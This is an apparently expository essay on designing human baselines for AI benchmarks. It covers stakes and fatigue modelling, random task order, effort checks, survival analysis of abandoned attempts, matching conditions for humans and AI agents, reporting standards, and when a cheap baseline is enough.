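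Bonuses can distort behaviour, which is a good reason to assign them at random. If half the participants can earn an extra $300 for a correct answer, the difference in scores between the two halves measures the bonus's effect. Equal scores would suggest that people were already trying, or that more effort doesn't help on these tasks. Lower scores in the bonus group could mean that people choked under pressure, and also testing a smaller bonus would help show where the harm begins. The bonus should reward exactly what the evaluation reports, unlike the points system at the FrontierMath competition.

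### A model with hours and stakes

If hours and stakes vary within a study, evaluators can estimate people's performance under more than one condition from the same data. Let p be the chance that a person solves a task. Then

log[p / (1 − p)] = a − b − f·h + g·s + k·h·s

The left side is the log-odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 75% chance, or odds of three to one, has log-odds of about 1.1. The terms on the right are:

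- a, the person's level when fresh and working for ordinary stakes
- b, the difficulty of the task
- h, the hours the person has already worked that day, and f, the log-odds they lose per hour (a person with good stamina has a small f)
- s, which is 0 for ordinary stakes and 1 for higher ones, and g, the gain from higher stakes at the start of the day
- k, the amount by which higher stakes slow the hourly decline

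Suppose that for a typical person and task, a − b is 0.8, f is 0.1, g is 0.3 and k is 0.05. The model then gives these chances of success:

| Condition | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, higher stakes | 1.1 | 75% |
| Fresh, ordinary stakes | 0.8 | 69% |
| After eight hours, higher stakes | 0.7 | 67% |
| After eight hours, ordinary stakes | 0 | 50% |
| Average over an eight-hour day, ordinary stakes | 0.8 falling to 0 | 60% |

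The first row is the estimate for fresh, motivated people, and the last is for people on an ordinary day. An AI system that solves 67% of such tasks scores eight points below the first estimate and seven points above the last. The ordinary-day estimate depends on how well the study reproduces ordinary stakes, and a flat fee for an online test may be a poor substitute for the stakes of a job.

For a whole benchmark, evaluators have to calculate each person's chance of success on each task and then average those chances. Averaging the log-odds first gives a different result. For example, log-odds of 3.1 and −0.9 on two tasks average 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance. The chances on the two tasks are 96% and 29%, which average 62%.

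The first two terms, a − b, are the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. Nguyen and Fithian use a related model for AI systems, in which the time a task takes people helps to predict its difficulty. The proposed terms for hours and stakes are a small statistical extension of the Rasch model. The straight-line decline is the weakest assumption, because people may perform steadily for hours and then fade. A larger study could fit a curve instead.

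Collecting enough data is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 70% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs nearly 1,400 independent attempts in each condition. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 90 per condition. METR's contractors made about 460 attempts on HCAST, typically around four per task. Testing the same people in every condition reduces the number needed, but most evaluations will only be able to estimate one f and one g for everybody. They will usually have too little data to estimate the interaction term k, since an interaction needs about four times the sample of a main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared task libraries, which would also let evaluators pool their data on hours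 and stakes.

### Why the order must be random

If everyone does the tasks in the same order, no amount of data can separate fatigue from difficulty. Suppose people do worse on the last task, which they reach after eight hours. The model fits equally well if that task is harder by 0.8 and nobody tires, or if the tasks are equally hard and people lose 0.1 an hour to fatigue. More generally, adding any number c to the hourly fatigue rate f, and subtracting c·h from the difficulty b of each task reached after h hours, leaves every prediction unchanged.

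If each person gets the tasks in their own random order, every task comes early for some people and late for others, so a difference between early and late attempts at the same task can't come from its difficulty. In a small group, chance may still put a hard task late too often, so it is better to choose orders in which each task appears equally often in each position.

Fatigue and practice both build up as people work through the tasks, so randomizing task order doesn't separate them. Varying the length of breaks at random can help, since a long break should relieve tiredness without erasing what people have learned. Slow workers reach each task later than fast ones, so a simple comparison by hours worked would partly compare slow people with fast ones. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing each task's start time or by using its assigned position in the analysis. If people go home early,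 evaluators should count the tasks they didn't reach as missing attempts rather than leave them out.

### Records of effort and sleep

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging when people start and finish, how long they are active or idle, and how often they revise their work. It also recommends exit interviews with people who withdraw. For a baseline, it would also be useful to ask people after each unfinished attempt whether they were stuck, bored, interrupted, out of time or attracted by a better-paid task, and to ask at the start of each session how many hours they slept and how long they have been awake. Because sleep isn't randomly assigned, people who slept badly may differ in other ways, so their answers can't be used to correct exactly for its effect.

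Checks on effort can exclude people who are trying. Suppose 20 of 200 participants aren't trying. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will exclude 16 people who weren't trying and nine who were, so more than a third of the people excluded would have been trying. If those nine are less able than average, removing them will make the baseline too high.

Evaluators can limit the damage by setting the exclusion rules beforehand and reporting the score with and without the exclusions. The guidelines recommend both, and also list performance thresholds as a possible check. For a human baseline, the threshold should be based on a separate qualifying test, because removing people who did badly on the benchmark itself automatically raises the human score. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a study of which chatbots people prefer, an AI monitor looked for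 one-word or repetitive messages, and the system gave people a warning and a chance to improve before excluding them. This seems kinder and keeps more of the sample, although the warning changes the stakes for those who receive it.

### Ten attempts at one task

Even a good pay scheme will leave some attempts unfinished. Suppose ten qualified programmers try the same task with an eight-hour limit. Five solve it, after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours. Four give up, after 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5 hours. The tenth is still working when time runs out.

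METR's method uses only the successful attempts, whose geometric mean time is 2.7 hours. This is too short whatever we assume about the four people who quit. Even if all four had been about to finish, the geometric mean for the whole group would have been at least 3.1 hours.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study before it ends, also uses the unfinished attempts. At each solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate takes the people still working, finds the share who don't solve the task at that moment, and multiplies these shares together:

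| Hours | People still working | Solve it now | Estimated share still without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 25% |

By this estimate, half of all qualified programmers would solve the task within about four hours and 75% within eight. The calculation assumes that the people who quit would have done as well from then on as those who stayed. That is plausible for someone interrupted by a phone call, but people mostly abandon tasks they find hard. Those who left were therefore probably further from a solution than those who carried on, which would make the 75% figure too high. Researchers can't detect this problem from the times alone, because a programmer who gave up and one who was interrupted leave the same record.

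Researchers can avoid the assumption by calculating lower and upper bounds on human performance. The lower bound is the result if none of the four would have finished within eight hours, and the upper bound is the result if each was about to finish.

| Assumption about the four who quit | Solved within eight hours | Time by which half have solved it |
|---|---|---|
| None would have finished | 50% | 6 hours |
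| They were like those who stayed | 75% | 4 hours |
| Each was about to finish | 90% | 3 hours |

An AI system that solves the task in 95% of its runs does better than these ten people whatever the missing outcomes were, and one that solves it in 40% does worse. A system at 70% could be ahead or behind, depending on those outcomes. The bounds account only for the missing outcomes, not for the usual uncertainty from having just ten people.

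Knowing why people stopped can narrow the range. If the first two quitters were called away and the other two were stuck, the evaluator can assume that the first two would have done as well as those who stayed and that the other two would have failed. The estimate becomes 61% solved, with half finishing within six hours. If the budget allows, it is better to pick some of the quitters at random and pay them well to continue, as survey researchers do with people who ignored the first questionnaire.

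Bounds become nearly useless when most people quit. On BrowseComp, the question writers answered 25% of the questions correctly and abandoned 71%, so with unlimited time their score could have been anywhere from 25% to 96%. But if the goal is to measure what people find in about two hours of searching, the abandoned questions count as failures and the score is 25%. Similarly, the attempt by the programmer who ran out of time is a failure if the goal is to measure what people can do in eight hours, but a censored attempt if the goal is to measure how long they need to finish.

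Combining many tasks in one survival curve also makes fatigue hard to detect. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure might be constant for each minute that a task takes people. Later analyses found that the risk falls as tasks get longer, and falls most steeply for people, which looks like the opposite of fatigue. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions against that interpretation because such curves can't separate changes during a task from differences between tasks. Suppose nobody tires, and the risk of failure in each hour is 10% for half of the tasks and 50% for the rest. The overall risk is 30% in the first hour but only 13% in the fifth, because by then most of the surviving attempts are at the safer tasks.

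### The machine's conditions

Evaluators should also state the conditions under which they test AI systems. METR generally gives people and AI agents the same instructions and tools. It runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and on tokens (the units of text a model processes), and then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. A run that stops at the token limit is also a censored attempt. Agents can give up too. Kwa and colleagues attributed half of the 32 failed runs they examined from OpenAI's o1 to abandoning the task too early, compared with eight of 31 for an older GPT-4 model. Newer agents may behave differently, but an evaluator who pays people to persist should at least tell the agent to keep going.

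The groups being compared need closely matched tools. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study in which people tried to reproduce published research with or without an AI agent. Both groups worked in standardised software environments with the same computing power. The group without AI could use documentation and forums, but not chatbots or AI-written search summaries. Such bans are hard to enforce. Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

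Humans and models should also get the same number of attempts, although repeated runs of one model tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The required success rate can also favour one side. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR usually reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, regardless of how often people succeed at tasks of that length. If people complete 40% of eight-hour tasks, an agent that completes 45% outperforms them, even though its 50% horizon is below eight hours. The 40% could be too low because people quit, so it should be reported with bounds.

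Giving people and agents equal time doesn't give them equal resources, since agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Equal spending can also favor agents. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs six hours and an agent run costs $10, the same money buys 60 runs, which is a large advantage if a test can pick out the correct answer. The best solution is to report both sides' scores at several budgets, along with the cost of each attempt and how the evaluator chose the final answer.

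### What to publish

*EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format, asks developers to publish each score with its metric and prompting configuration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to report any important differences between the human and AI tests, and to give a reason if the human figure is not the mean. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and provide another point of reference.

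Practice is well behind this. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave basic questions open: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The necessary information can be brief, as in this invented example:

> Twenty-four accountants with a median of six years' experience each did four tasks in random order, in two sessions of at most two hours on separate days. They had slept a median of seven hours. All earned $80 an hour, and a randomly chosen half could earn $100 more for each correct table. Eleven of the 96 attempts ended early, seven because the person was stuck.

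### When a cheap baseline is enough

Some gaps are too large for people's condition to matter, and a full study of fatigue and stakes would then waste experts' time. Let M be the machine's score and H the human score, as before. A cheap baseline is enough to establish that the machine is ahead if

M − H > u + e

Here u is the most that people's scores could plausibly rise under the target condition, and e is a margin for sampling error. If people are ahead, the evaluator should instead estimate how far their scores could plausibly fall. Adding u and e is deliberately cautious.

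Choosing u takes judgement. When many people quit, u comes from the best-case bound. Otherwise, it should come from results for similar people doing similar work, with some room for error. Ten points might be reasonable for paid adults on a test of a few hours, given that Brazilian exam candidates lost about seven over a day. It would be too small for unpaid schoolchildren, since prizes raised Indian pupils' early scores by 16 points.

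With u at 10 points and e at 15, Claude Opus 5's 63-point lead over Mercor's accountants passes easily, but o4-mini's three-point lead over the average FrontierMath team fails even with no allowance for sampling error. A pass shows only that people's condition doesn't account for which side came out ahead. Microsoft's o3 result also passes, with a 59-point lead over the physicians, but the rule doesn't estimate what the physicians would have scored with colleagues and a search engine. Claims about the exact size of a gap, or when a machine took the lead, need the fuller design.

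For baselines measured in time, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging four attempts reduces that factor to about 1.7, so a 20% slowdown from fatigue would still be too small to detect on any one task. Over 200 tasks, much of the noise averages out, but the slowdown remains because it affects every task in the same direction. Even so, it is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which often puts a model's horizon within a factor of two either way. Under those conditions, METR would gain more from adding long tasks with measured human times than from correcting for fatigue.

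When a cheap baseline fails the test, the evaluator can add more participants instead of starting again. The new participants do the same tasks in random order, and half of the participants are assigned to the higher bonus. If the bonus makes little difference, the evaluator can lower the part of u that allows for poor motivation and apply the rule again.
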